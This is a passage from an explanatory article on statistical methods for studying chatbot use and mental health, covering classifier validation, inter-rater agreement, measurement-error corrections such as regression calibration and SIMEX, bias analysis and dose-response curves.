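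When researchers can read the chats, they find such problems and rewrite the question. Anthropic says its own teams do this many times over several weeks. The outside groups in its pilot could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to rely on trial runs on WildChat, which leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic says this is why some of their questions did not work as intended on Claude's real traffic, where nobody could read the chats to check.

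The mismatch would matter even for a well-worded question. If a classifier for emotional distress wrongly flags 20% of fiction and 0.5% of everything else, its specificity is 93.7% in a collection where 30% of chats are fiction and 99.1% in traffic where 2% are. A researcher who used the first figure to correct results from the traffic could get a negative prevalence.

WildChat may also differ from ordinary use because, as *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns, the way it collected chats may have encouraged people to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. Companies have relied on it anyway. Anthropic tested the definitions for its study of affective conversations on WildChat chats that its staff had labelled by hand. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says that its researchers did not read users' messages in their large study of ChatGPT. They validated the study's classifiers on 149 WildChat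 conversations, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*.

### When human readers disagree

Even where people can read the chats, they may not agree on what is in them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's *kappa*, which allows for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each reader gives each answer. If two readers each say "no" to 95% of cases, they will agree on about 90% of cases even if they choose at random which ones get a "no".

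Two clinicians rated each of the 185 reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed, and a third settled their disagreements.

| What the clinicians rated | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (implied) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.5% | 94% | 0.92 |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 73.5% | 45% | 0.52 |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 60% | 0.35 |
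| Harm to others | 93.5% | 91% | 0.27 |

Two clinicians can hardly miss a description of self-harm in a report. But they have to infer from a few paragraphs whether an illness is new, and their agreement on this exceeded chance by only about a third of the maximum possible. Harm to others has high percentage agreement but the lowest kappa, because almost all the agreement was about reports that did not mention it. If each clinician had found it in nine reports, and only three of these were the same, they would have agreed on 93.5% of all reports, with a kappa of about 0.30.

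Percentage agreement is hard to interpret on its own because raters agree more often by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. After correcting for chance, that is a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were bad, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were.

For a study of delusions, the row on validated beliefs is the most worrying because it is close to the exposure the study needs to measure. If clinicians agree only moderately, a classifier that often differs from one of them may be no worse than a second clinician, but comparing it with that one clinician cannot show that it is accurate. Agreement is lower for some other categories in chatbot research. The Thoughtful Technologist post gives a kappa between human readers of 0.46 for the topic of a ChatGPT conversation and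 0.13 for the quality of the interaction.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, is a better example of how to validate a classifier because the researchers read conversations from the population they were studying. One of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the classifier's answers. Agreement was substantial, and the classifier's most common mistake, made in 15 conversations, was to label a personal chat as work because the person had written in a professional style. But because only one person labelled the conversations, the study doesn't show how often a second reader would have disagreed.

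### Combining machine and human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine labels. Suppose a classifier labels 24% of a million conversations as involving emotional support. People then read a random 1,000 of the million and find emotional support in 20%, while the classifier found it in 23% of the same 1,000. The classifier's rate is therefore about 3 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 24 − 3 = 21%.

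The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the classifier and the readers disagreed on 60 of the 1,000 conversations, the combined estimate has a margin of about 1.5 points. Readers would have to label about 2,700 conversations to get the same margin without the classifier.

The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate, since the human labels reveal its average error. But it assumes that those labels are right, so any confusion about what counts as a validated belief carries over into the results. The labelled conversations must also be a random sample of the ones being studied, or a sample drawn with known probabilities, and should not have been used to tune the classifier. Labelled chats from WildChat are not such a sample of conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. *How people use ChatGPT*, a blog post about OpenAI's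 large study, says that the study's privacy rules prevented the researchers from using the method. Asking users for permission to read their chats would help, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Rare categories are hard to measure even when researchers have permission to read conversations. In the earlier example, with a true prevalence of 0.15%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain one or two real cases, and the classifier would wrongly flag about ten others. The basic method would then be less precise than using the human labels alone, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points instead of roughly 0.2. Later versions of the method let researchers give the machine labels less weight, which avoids this loss of precision but improves little on the human labels alone.

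A more efficient approach is to read mostly flagged conversations and correct for this when calculating prevalence. Reading 500 of the 11,335 would turn up about 60 real cases, enough to put the prevalence of *detected* cases at 0.135%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. Missed cases are harder to find because there are only 150 among nearly 989,000 unflagged conversations. A team that read 500 of those would almost certainly find none, and that result would still be compatible with thousands of missed cases.

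All these corrections apply to averages. They can give a better estimate of how many conversations involve suicidal planning, but they do not show which flagged users were false alarms. A study that compares flagged users' later health with everyone else's therefore still includes those false alarms in its exposed group.

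## How measurement error changes an estimated effect, and how to correct it

A false alarm from a classifier and a wrong answer to a survey question both put someone in the wrong exposure group. Suppose that 10,000 people include 2,000 heavy chatbot users, and that 15% of the heavy users and 10% of everyone else become depressed within a year, so the true risk ratio is 1.50. Researchers try to identify the heavy users with a survey question that has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, both the same for people who become depressed and people who don't.

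| Group | People | Became depressed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly heavy users | 2,000 | 300 | 15.0% |
| Truly not heavy users | 8,000 | 800 | 10.0% |
| Classed as heavy users | 1,200 heavy + 800 not = 2,000 | 180 + 80 = 260 | 13.0% |
| Classed as not heavy users | 800 heavy + 7,200 not = 8,000 | 120 + 720 = 840 | 10.5% |

The observed risk ratio is 13.0 divided by 10.5, or 1.24. The question classes the right number of people as heavy users, because it misses 800 heavy users and wrongly includes 800 other people, but 40% of the people in that group are not heavy users. The difference in risk falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5. Epidemiologists call this shrinking towards zero *attenuation*. Attenuation is worse when exposure is rare. If only 500 of the 10,000 were heavy users, the question would class 300 of them and 950 other people as heavy users, and the observed risk ratio would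 be 1.11.

### Random error in an amount

Attenuation has a simple formula when researchers measure exposure as an amount, such as minutes a day. The formula assumes *classical error*, in which the reported amount is the true amount plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the true amount or the outcome. Then

observed slope = R × true slope,

R = variance of true exposure / (variance of true exposure + variance of error).

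R is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the variation in a measured exposure that reflects true variation. The US National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, gives the derivation. A regression slope is the covariance of exposure and outcome divided by the variance of exposure. Random error doesn't change the covariance, because it is unrelated to the outcome, but it adds to the variance, so the estimated slope is smaller. If true use has a standard deviation of 30 minutes and the errors do too, R is 900/1,800, or 0.5. A true rise of 1 point on the PHQ-9 for each extra hour of daily use would then appear as half a point. Classical error in the PHQ-9 score would make the slope less precise but would not bias it.

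Under the same assumption, R is the square of the correlation between measured and true exposure. In the browsing study by McKinley and her colleagues, people's answers correlated at 0.329 with their Chrome histories. Taking the histories as the truth, R is about 0.11, and the slope shrinks to roughly a ninth of its true size. The correlation between use and an outcome shrinks less, to about a third. The sample needed to detect an effect rises about ninefold, so a study that would need 1,000 people with exact measurements needs about 9,200 with these answers. In *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on five myths about measurement error, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) note that the increase can be fiftyfold or more when reliability is low. They also point out that a large sample makes up for the lost precision but does not correct the bias in the slope.

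The factor of nine is uncertain. The 0.329 is a rank correlation, which compares the order of people on two lists and not the amounts, so its square is only a rough guide to R. The Chrome histories are also imperfect. If the histories and the answers contain independent random errors, the squared correlation is the product of their reliability ratios. If the histories had an R of 0.5, the answers would have an R of about 0.22, and the slope would shrink to between a fourth and a fifth of its true value.

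Errors may also vary with true use, because people who never use AI can only overstate their use and people at the top of the scale can only understate it. According to the National Cancer Institute, diet studies find that people who eat little tend to over-report and people who eat a lot tend to under-report. This pattern narrows the range of reported use, which pushes the slope up. If everyone reported half of their true minutes, with no other error, the slope per reported minute would be twice the true one. In Interphone, light callers underestimated their use and heavy callers overestimated it, which shrinks the slope more than random error alone would. Simply multiplying an estimate by nine can give absurd results. In the Perlis survey, it would turn the 1.08-point difference between once-a-day users and never-users into about 10 points on a 27-point scale.

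R can be below 1 even with perfect logs. If the outcome depends on a person's usual use over a year, an exact record of one week measures that use with error, because the week may have been unusual.

### When error does not weaken the result

It is unsafe, for several separate reasons, to conclude that a true effect must be larger than the estimate because the exposure measure was crude. Authors often argue this on the grounds that crude measures weaken associations.

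Chance can make a particular estimate too high even when the bias is towards zero. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, stress that bias describes the average over many repetitions of a study. If the opening example had only 1,000 people, with 200 of them classed as heavy users, the average observed difference would still be 2.5 points. But single studies would vary widely around that average, and about one in six would show more than the true 5 points. In a study of this size, a difference must reach about 5 points to be statistically significant. Nearly all the significant results would therefore overstate the effect, and journals are more likely to publish significant results.

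The rule can also fail when exposure has more than two groups. Suppose that 5,000 people never use a chatbot, 3,000 use one occasionally and 2,000 use one heavily, and that their risks of depression are 10%, 10% and 20%, so occasional use has no effect. If 30% of the heavy users, whether or not they are depressed, call themselves occasional users, the risk in the occasional group rises to 11.7%, and occasional use appears to raise the risk by 17%. If the same 30% say that they never use a chatbot, the risk among people recorded as never using one rises to 11.1%, and occasional use appears to lower the risk.

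Dividing an amount into groups can turn non-differential error into differential error, as van Smeden and colleagues explain. In the opening example, half of the 2,000 heavy users might be only just above the cutoff, with a 12% risk of depression, and the other half far above it, with an 18% risk. If random error, unrelated to mood, moves half of the first group below the cutoff and none of the second, the question has a sensitivity of 80% for people who become depressed and 74% for the rest, because people who become depressed are more often far above the cutoff.

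*Berkson error* causes no attenuation in a linear model. It arises when researchers give everyone in a group the group's average, as in *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, where workers in the same group share one estimated exposure. If a school knows only the average minutes of chatbot use in each class and assigns that figure to every pupil, the true amounts scatter around the assigned ones, whereas with classical error the measured amounts scatter around the true ones. The slope is right on average, provided that pupils' deviations from their class average are unrelated to the confounders and don't affect the outcome in other ways, but the study still loses power. A researcher who mistook this for classical error and divided the slope by an R of 0.5 would double a correct estimate.

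Brenner, Savitz and colleagues (1992) found that comparisons between whole regions can exaggerate an effect. With the survey question from the opening table, the measured share of heavy users is 20% in a region where the true share is 20%, but only 30% in a region where the true share is 40%. The risk of depression is 11% in the first region and 12% in the second. A line through these risks, plotted against the measured shares, implies a risk of 9% if nobody used chatbots heavily and 19% if everyone did, a ratio of 2.1. When researchers compare individuals using the same question, with the same errors, the ratio is 1.24.

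When a confounder is measured with error, adjusting for it removes only part of its influence on the result. In the earlier example, isolation alone gave daily users a risk ratio of 1.7. Adjusting for a perfect measure of isolation would bring the ratio to 1. If the question about isolation has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, adjustment brings it only to about 1.5. Ogburn and VanderWeele, in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification*, proved that adjusting for a misclassified yes-or-no confounder gives a result between the unadjusted and the true one, unless the effect of the exposure runs in opposite directions in the confounder's two groups. A small association that remains "after adjustment for loneliness" may therefore still be due to loneliness. When both the exposure and a confounder contain random error, the result can be too large or too small, as Brakenhoff, van Smeden and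 colleagues (2018) showed with three studies of cardiovascular risk in *Random measurement error*.

### Use and mood from the same questionnaire

The most important exception for chatbot surveys is *correlated error*, in which errors in measuring exposure are correlated with errors in measuring the outcome. This is a particular risk when one questionnaire measures both, as *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* warns about studies of workplace and environmental hazards.

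Suppose that, in a sample of 10,000 people, 10% use a chatbot daily, 30% are depressed, and the two are unrelated. One person in a hundred ticks the highest option on every question without reading it, and everyone else answers truthfully.

| Reported use | Truthful answers | Highest-option answers | Total | Reported as depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 990 (297 depressed) | 100 (all "depressed") | 1,090 | 397 (36.4%) |
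| Less than daily | 8,910 (2,673 depressed) | 0 | 8,910 | 2,673 (30.0%) |

The odds ratio is 1.34, slightly above the 1.29 in the Perlis survey, and it comes entirely from 100 careless respondents. Neither the error in reported chatbot use nor the error in reported mood is differential, because these respondents are no more likely than others to be depressed or to use a chatbot. If the researchers took chatbot use from logs, the association would disappear, even though the same respondents still gave false answers about their mood. Checks for careless answers would help, but a fairly good check could still miss one respondent in a hundred.

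Less extreme habits, such as choosing high numbers on any scale or playing down anything that sounds like a problem, have the same effect.

Even misclassification that is almost non-differential may not bias an estimate towards zero, as Jurek and her colleagues showed in a *Brief report* (2008). In the opening table, lowering the specificity from 0.90 to 0.84 for people who become depressed, with everything else unchanged, raises the observed risk ratio from 1.24 to 1.51.

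### Validation substudies

Researchers have had ways to correct for these errors for decades but seldom use them. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of high-impact journals in which 44% of research papers mentioned measurement error and only 3% investigated or corrected it. The main introduction to the subject, *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (Keogh, Shaw and colleagues), covers the corrections and the extra data they require. Both papers come from STRATOS, an international initiative that produces statistical guidance for observational studies.

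Those data usually come from a *validation substudy*, a subsample in which researchers compare the cheap exposure measure with a more accurate one. In the opening example, they might pick 500 of the 10,000 people at random and obtain their complete usage records.

| | Records show heavy use | Records show no heavy use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey says heavy user | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Survey says not | 40 | 360 | 400 |

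The table gives a sensitivity of 60/100 and a specificity of 360/400. It also shows that a person classed as a heavy user has a 60% chance of being one, while a person not classed as a heavy user has a 10% chance of being one.

The better measure doesn't have to be perfect, but its errors must average zero for each person and be independent of the errors in the survey. Browser histories fail the first condition because they leave out phone apps. If a record includes only half of everyone's minutes, a correction based on it will produce a slope twice as large as the true one. The substudy also has to measure the exposure that the study is about. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial that gave students access to AI and measured their use with both ChatGPT logs and questionnaires. In both, the most common use was getting concepts explained, but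 students reported drafting and editing text with AI less often than the logs showed. A substudy that checked only whether students used AI would not have detected this difference.

Borrowing R from another study's substudy is risky because R depends on how much true use varies. If errors have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, R is 0.8 when the standard deviation of true use is 60 minutes and 0.31 when it is 20 minutes. The 0.329 from members of the American public is therefore a poor basis for correcting a survey of students who nearly all use ChatGPT every day.

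When no better measure exists, researchers can ask the same question twice and treat the disagreement as error. This works only for classical error. Someone who always forgets the one-line questions they asked a chatbot will leave them out both times, so comparing the two answers won't reveal the mistake.

### Regression calibration

The most common correction is *regression calibration*, which replaces each person's reported exposure with the best estimate of their true exposure. On the opening table, it takes four steps:

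1. From the substudy, take the chance of truly being a heavy user, which is 0.6 for people classed as heavy users and 0.1 for everyone else.
2. Give all 10,000 people one of these two values in place of their survey answer.
3. Compare the outcomes. Risk rises by 2.5 points (from 10.5% to 13.0%) as the estimated exposure rises by 0.5, which makes 5 points for a full step from 0 to 1.
4. Extend the line to both ends. At 0 the risk is 10.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 10%, and at 1 it is 15%, so the risk ratio is 1.50.

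The method works because it replaces classical error with Berkson error. People assigned the value 0.6 include both heavy users and others, but their true average is 0.6, and errors around a group's true average don't bias the slope.

When the exposure is an amount, such as minutes, researchers use the substudy to fit an equation that predicts recorded minutes from reported minutes and the confounders, then apply it to everyone. COSMOS corrected its participants' call times with operator records in much this way. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, explain that the equation must contain the same confounders as the final analysis. In their example, the odds ratio of high blood pressure for a 20% increase in dietary potassium was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.96). When they left one confounder, dietary supplement use, out of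 the final analysis but kept it in the equation, the odds ratio was 0.90 and no longer statistically significant.

This rule creates a dilemma when a variable that predicts use also lies on the path from use to outcome. Hours of sleep might help predict late-night chatting. But if chatting harms mood by reducing sleep, adjusting for sleep removes part of the effect under study, and including sleep only in the equation that predicts use biases the result.

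The uncertainty needs correcting too, because standard software treats the predicted exposure as known. In the potassium example, this made the standard error 11% too small. Boe and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*, which means redrawing the participants at random and repeating the whole procedure, usually at least 1,000 times. For the chatbot example, the corrected risk ratio of 1.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.17 to 1.92, compared with 1.09 to 1.41 for the uncorrected 1.24. The interval is higher but also much wider, so the correction has removed bias without strengthening the evidence for an effect. Greenland and Gustafson (2006) make this point about the direction of an association in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*. It also applies to many papers that describe an effect as "underestimated" because of crude measurement.

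Regression calibration assumes non-differential error. It is exact for some linear models and approximate for the logistic models that produce odds ratios. In logistic models, it works best when the effect is modest, the error is small or the outcome is rare. Depression is often not a rare outcome, since it affects a quarter or more of many survey samples.

### Simulation-extrapolation

To use *simulation-extrapolation* (SIMEX), researchers need to know only the size of the random error. They add more error to the data, see how the estimate changes, and extend that trend back to zero error.

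Suppose the true slope is 1 and R is 0.5, so the ordinary analysis gives 0.50. The researchers add random noise with half the variance of the original error and get an average slope of 0.40. With noise of equal variance they get 0.33, and with twice the variance 0.25. They plot these slopes against the added variance, measured as a multiple of the original error variance, then fit a curve and extend it to −1, which stands for removing all the original error.

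The weak step in SIMEX is the choice of extrapolation curve. In this example the exact curve returns the true slope of 1, but a quadratic, which analysts often use, reaches only about 0.75. In more complicated analyses, nobody knows the exact curve. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) also reports that there has been very little work on using SIMEX when several variables contain error, and its own example has up to 18 such variables. A survey in which chatbot use, loneliness and depression are all self-reported is closer to that situation than to one where a single variable contains error.

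Even so, SIMEX was the most accurate method overall in the comparison by Sedki and colleagues, who had expected it to come last. Separate teams applied several corrections to simulated data without knowing the true relationship. The reported results cover 1,500 datasets and five shapes, including a straight line and a J. Regression calibration matched SIMEX on the straight line but had an average squared error more than ten times as large on the J. No method was best in every case. The simulated errors were always non-differential, and R was never below 0.5, so the comparison gives little evidence about how the corrections would perform on an exposure measure with an R near 0.11.

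Both methods can also work without a substudy if researchers assume a value for the error variance, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains. The accuracy of the result then depends on the assumed value, so a paper should report results for several values.

### Multiple imputation

*Multiple imputation* treats true exposure as missing data for everyone outside the substudy. Researchers fill in the missing values using a model that predicts true exposure from the survey answer, the confounders and the outcome. They draw each value at random from the distribution the model predicts, and repeat this to create several complete datasets. They then analyse each dataset and combine the results. The spread between the estimates shows how much uncertainty the missing values add.

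Leaving the outcome out of the prediction biases the estimate, although including it can look like cheating. Among people classed as heavy users in the opening example, 69% of those who became depressed truly were heavy users, compared with 59% of those who did not. A team that ignored this difference and randomly assigned true heavy use to 60% of people classed as heavy users and 10% of everyone else, whatever their outcome, would get a risk ratio of 1.12, further from the truth than the uncorrected 1.24.

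Because the imputation model includes the outcome, multiple imputation can correct for differential error, which the standard versions of regression calibration and SIMEX cannot. But the substudy must include enough people with the outcome. A random 500 would contain about 55 people who became depressed, only 15 of them heavy users, which is too few to learn how depressed people misreport. Researchers would do better to select more depressed people for the substudy and account for this in the analysis. In the comparison by Sedki and colleagues, multiple imputation performed worse than SIMEX and regression calibration, but the comparison did not include differential error, where multiple imputation has its main advantage.

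### Quantitative bias analysis

Most chatbot studies have no substudy, but researchers can still do a *quantitative bias analysis*, which recalculates a result under stated assumptions about its errors. For a yes-or-no exposure, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to people with and without the outcome.

In the opening example, they subtract 10% of each group's size from the number classed as heavy users and divide by 0.60 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.5. This gives (260 − 110) / 0.5 = 300 heavy users among the 1,100 people who became depressed, and (1,740 − 890) / 0.5 = 1,700 among the other 8,900. The risk ratio is 1.50 again. Researchers who did not know the sensitivity and specificity would try other values:

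| Sensitivity and specificity, became depressed | Sensitivity and specificity, did not | Corrected risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 1.55 |
| 0.60 and 0.87 | 0.60 and 0.87 | 1.67 |
| 0.60 and 0.93 | 0.60 and 0.93 | 1.41 |
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 1.98 |
| 0.60 and 0.85 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.80 | Impossible |

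The data rule out the last row, because false positives alone would account for all 2,000 people classed as heavy users. They don't rule out the row above it, in which chatbots have almost no effect and depressed people are slightly more likely to overstate their use. In a fuller version of this analysis, researchers draw thousands of values from plausible ranges and report the spread of the corrected results. Van Smeden and colleagues cite a study that did this for pregnant women's reports of flu vaccination.

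The same calculation can be applied to the dispute over the Perlis survey. Before adjustment, about 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression said they used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of the rest. If the true share were 9.6% in both groups and only depressed people exaggerated, about 3% of the depressed people who were not daily users would have to claim daily use to produce the whole gap. A small amount of exaggeration would therefore be enough to support Ellis and Ferguson's argument, though neither showed that it happened. Underreporting matters much less. If the question missed 46% of daily users regardless of mood, as the comparison with Verasight's poll suggested it might, and nobody overstated their use, correction would raise the unadjusted risk ratio only from 1.24 to 1.27.

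A validation substudy could settle this. It would need usage records from about 500 depressed people who are not daily users, and from a similar group without depression, to estimate a 3% rate of false claims of daily use to within 1.5 points either way.

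## Estimating a dose-response curve

The corrections above mostly apply to comparisons of two groups, heavy users and everyone else. A *dose-response curve* expresses the outcome as a function of the amount or intensity of exposure. It is a larger claim because it predicts how the same people would fare at 15, 60 and 180 minutes of chatbot use a day. Write Y(d) for the depression score a person would have after a year at d minutes a day. The causal curve is the average of Y(d) over everyone at each d. Researchers instead observe the average score of the people who chose d minutes, which matches the causal curve only if people who chose different amounts are otherwise alike.

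### Gradients as evidence

Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, listed a dose-response gradient among nine things to look for before calling an association causal. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, gave yearly death rates from lung cancer of 0.07 per 1,000 among doctors who did not smoke, 0.57 at 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. For a third factor to explain these deaths, it would have to become more common with every step up in smoking, and Hill thought such a factor should be easy to detect. He wrote that the causal case would have been weaker, though not necessarily destroyed, if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers.

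If distress leads people to use chatbots more, distress alone produces a dose-response gradient. For example, if 40% of distressed people and 10% of other people are depressed regardless of how much they use chatbots, heavier users will still have higher rates of depression because more of them are distressed.

| | Never use | Use weekly | Use daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed people (1,000) | 200 | 300 | 500 |
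| Other people (3,000) | 1,800 | 900 | 300 |
| Depressed, out of all in the column | 260 of 2,000 (13%) | 210 of 1,200 (17.5%) | 230 of 800 (29%) |

Here a single yes-or-no factor is enough to make risk rise with each step in exposure. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) conclude that a dose-response gradient is weaker evidence of causation than epidemiologists usually think, because it "can easily arise from confounding". They contrast this with GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, in which a gradient can raise an observational finding from low to moderate certainty.

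A steep gradient is harder to explain by confounding than a shallow one. Hill's heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers, and a yes-or-no confounder could explain that only if it were at least 32 times as common among the heaviest smokers as among non-smokers. The unadjusted risk ratio for daily users in the Perlis survey was 1.24, so a confounder that strongly affects depression would need to be only slightly more common among daily users to explain it. Hill thought other habits of smokers were a plausible explanation for their higher death rate from coronary thrombosis, which was at most double that of non-smokers.

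The lack of a gradient does not show that an exposure is harmless either. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes that studies found no dose-response relationship between inhaled corticosteroids and lung function in asthma patients, although the drugs presumably work. Chatbots could likewise do all their harm in the first few uses, or only above some high level of use.

The survey by Perlis and colleagues compared several frequencies of AI use, but the shape of the dose-response curve remains uncertain. Apart from the 11,338 people who never used AI, between 1,053 and 2,891 people gave each answer. People who used AI several times a day scored slightly lower on the PHQ-9 than those who used it once a day, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups' differences from never-users overlap heavily (0.35 to 1.37 points and 0.55 to 1.62 points, respectively). The true change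 from once-a-day to several-times-a-day use could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about half a point. The curve may therefore level off, turn down or keep climbing, and distress could produce any of these shapes.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a survey of 952 people, found that people who had used generative AI reported about as much distress from psychosis-like experiences as people who never had. But the 113 who used it several times a day or more had an average distress score of 21.8, against 12.7 for less frequent users. Use may become harmful above some threshold, but it is equally possible that people who are already distressed use chatbots more often.

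### Choosing the scale

A curve needs a horizontal axis, and people who are identical on one scale can be far apart on another. Consider three people over the same 12 months:

| Use during the year | Total hours | Minutes a day now | Minutes a day ten months ago | Months since first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes a day for the first three months, then none | 180 | 0 | 120 | 12 |
| 30 minutes a day all year | 180 | 30 | 30 | 12 |
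| 120 minutes a day for the last three months | 180 | 120 | 0 | 3 |

All of these scales except tenure are versions of one formula. If m₀ is a person's use this month, m₁ last month and so on, then

dose = w₀m₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Setting every weight w to 1 gives cumulative use. Setting all but w₀ to zero gives current use, and setting all but w₁₀ to zero gives use lagged by ten months. Weights that shrink with each month back describe an effect that fades. Choosing the weights requires an assumption about how the harm works. Lost sleep should depend mainly on minutes of use the night before, while a gradual loss of friends might depend on total use over a year.

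The choice of exposure measure can determine whether a safe level seems to exist. *Challenges in defining thresholds for health effects* describes a reanalysis of a study of silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, in German porcelain workers. The reanalysis found a threshold for average intensity of exposure but none for cumulative exposure, though both results are uncertain because the original study had only 40 cases. A chatbot study could similarly find a threshold for minutes per day but none for total hours.

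How long people have used a chatbot may matter separately from how much they use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial in which people temporarily gave up AI, the benefit varied with the age of their ChatGPT accounts but not with their daily minutes of use.

Lagged measures of use help because this year's mood cannot have caused last year's chats. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that how intensively people used companion chatbots at a first survey did not predict their well-being at a second (a coefficient of −0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). That counts against a large and lasting effect. But a lagged analysis would miss an effect that faded within weeks, and this one covered only people who were still using the chatbots, so it left out anyone who quit because they felt worse.

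Total minutes also combine different kinds of use. In *Beyond Frequency*, 87.0% of the students used generative AI to look up information and 19.3% used it for chat or companionship, so a scale of total use would largely measure searching. Researchers who try several scales and report the steepest curve will find gradients by chance, so it is better to choose the scale before seeing the outcomes.

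### Cutting a scale into groups

Many studies divide the amount of use into groups, which makes results easy to report but discards much of the information. For example, a cut-off at 60 minutes puts people at 59 and 61 minutes in different groups, and people at 61 and 300 minutes in the same group.

The size of the "effect" then depends on where the cutoff falls. Suppose the true curve is a straight line, and the risk of depression is 10% at zero use and rises by 5 percentage points with each hour of daily use. Suppose also that use averages 30 minutes a day and follows an exponential distribution, in which many people use a chatbot a little and a few use it a lot.

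| Cut-off for "heavy use" | Share of people above it | Risk below | Risk above | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.28 |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 1.36 |
| 120 minutes | 2% | 12.3% | 22.5% | 1.83 |

Three teams could publish these ratios and seem to disagree about chatbots when they differ only in how they define "heavy" use. Error in the measured minutes adds to the problem. *A Simulation Study of Categorizing Continuous Exposure Variables Measured with Error*, written for autism research, varied the cut-off in a simulated population of one million. The odds ratio tended to stay below 2 when the cut-off was near the middle of the range and to exceed 2 when it was near either end. It also fluctuated at the extremes.

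A low cut-off can hide an effect confined to the heaviest users. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues followed people across three survey waves between June 2024 and January 2025, and counted anyone who used AI several times a week or more as a high-frequency user. Those people's later PHQ-9 scores differed from the others' by −0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The team now thinks that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. But in the team's spring 2025 survey, 46% of the people who met this definition used AI less than daily. If only daily use did harm, and it added one point, the difference for such a mixed group would be about half a point, which is just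 inside the confidence interval.

### Flexible curves

The opposite mistake is to force a straight line through the data. *Modeling non-linear relationships in epidemiological data* warns that a straight-line estimate can be too high or too low when the true relationship bends. The simplest alternative is a line with one bend:

risk = b₀ + b₁x + b₂(x − 60)₊

Here x is minutes a day, and the small plus sign means the bracket counts as zero when it is negative. The slope is b₁ up to 60 minutes and b₁ + b₂ after that. This model works well if researchers know where the slope should change, but they seldom do.

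A *restricted cubic spline* lets the data bend the curve at several places. Researchers choose a few values of x, called knots, and the spline joins smooth pieces of curve at them. With four knots t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ the formula is

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂s₁(x) + b₃s₂(x),

sⱼ(x) = (x − tⱼ)₊³ − (x − t₃)₊³ (t₄ − tⱼ)/(t₄ − t₃) + (x − t₄)₊³ (t₃ − tⱼ)/(t₄ − t₃).

Below the first knot every s is zero, so the curve is a straight line. Above the last knot the cubic terms cancel and the curve is straight again, which keeps it from swinging sharply where there are few people. In between it can rise, flatten or turn. The useful quantities are differences such as f(60) − f(10), the gap in the outcome between people at 60 minutes and people at 10, so there is no need to interpret b₂ or b₃ separately. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the curve is a straight line, so testing them together checks for any bend.

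Analysts often place spline knots at fixed percentiles of exposure, such as the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th in the example code of *Dose-response meta-analysis*. This does not work for chatbot use in a general population, because many people have zero exposure. More than half of the Perlis sample never used AI, so the first two knots would both be at zero. It is better to model non-use with a separate yes-or-no term and fit the spline among users, which also keeps other differences between non-users and users from distorting the curve.

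A more flexible curve is estimated less precisely, especially in small samples. In a study of 1,000 users, only 50 lie beyond a knot at the 95th percentile, and worries about heavy use are mostly about them. A published curve should show its confidence band and the number of users in each part of its range.

### How error hides a threshold

The recorded minutes limit where a spline can bend. Suppose the true risk of depression is 10% for people who use a chatbot for less than 60 minutes a day and 20% for people who use it for more. Researchers sort people into four groups by reported use, and the reports are often wrong.

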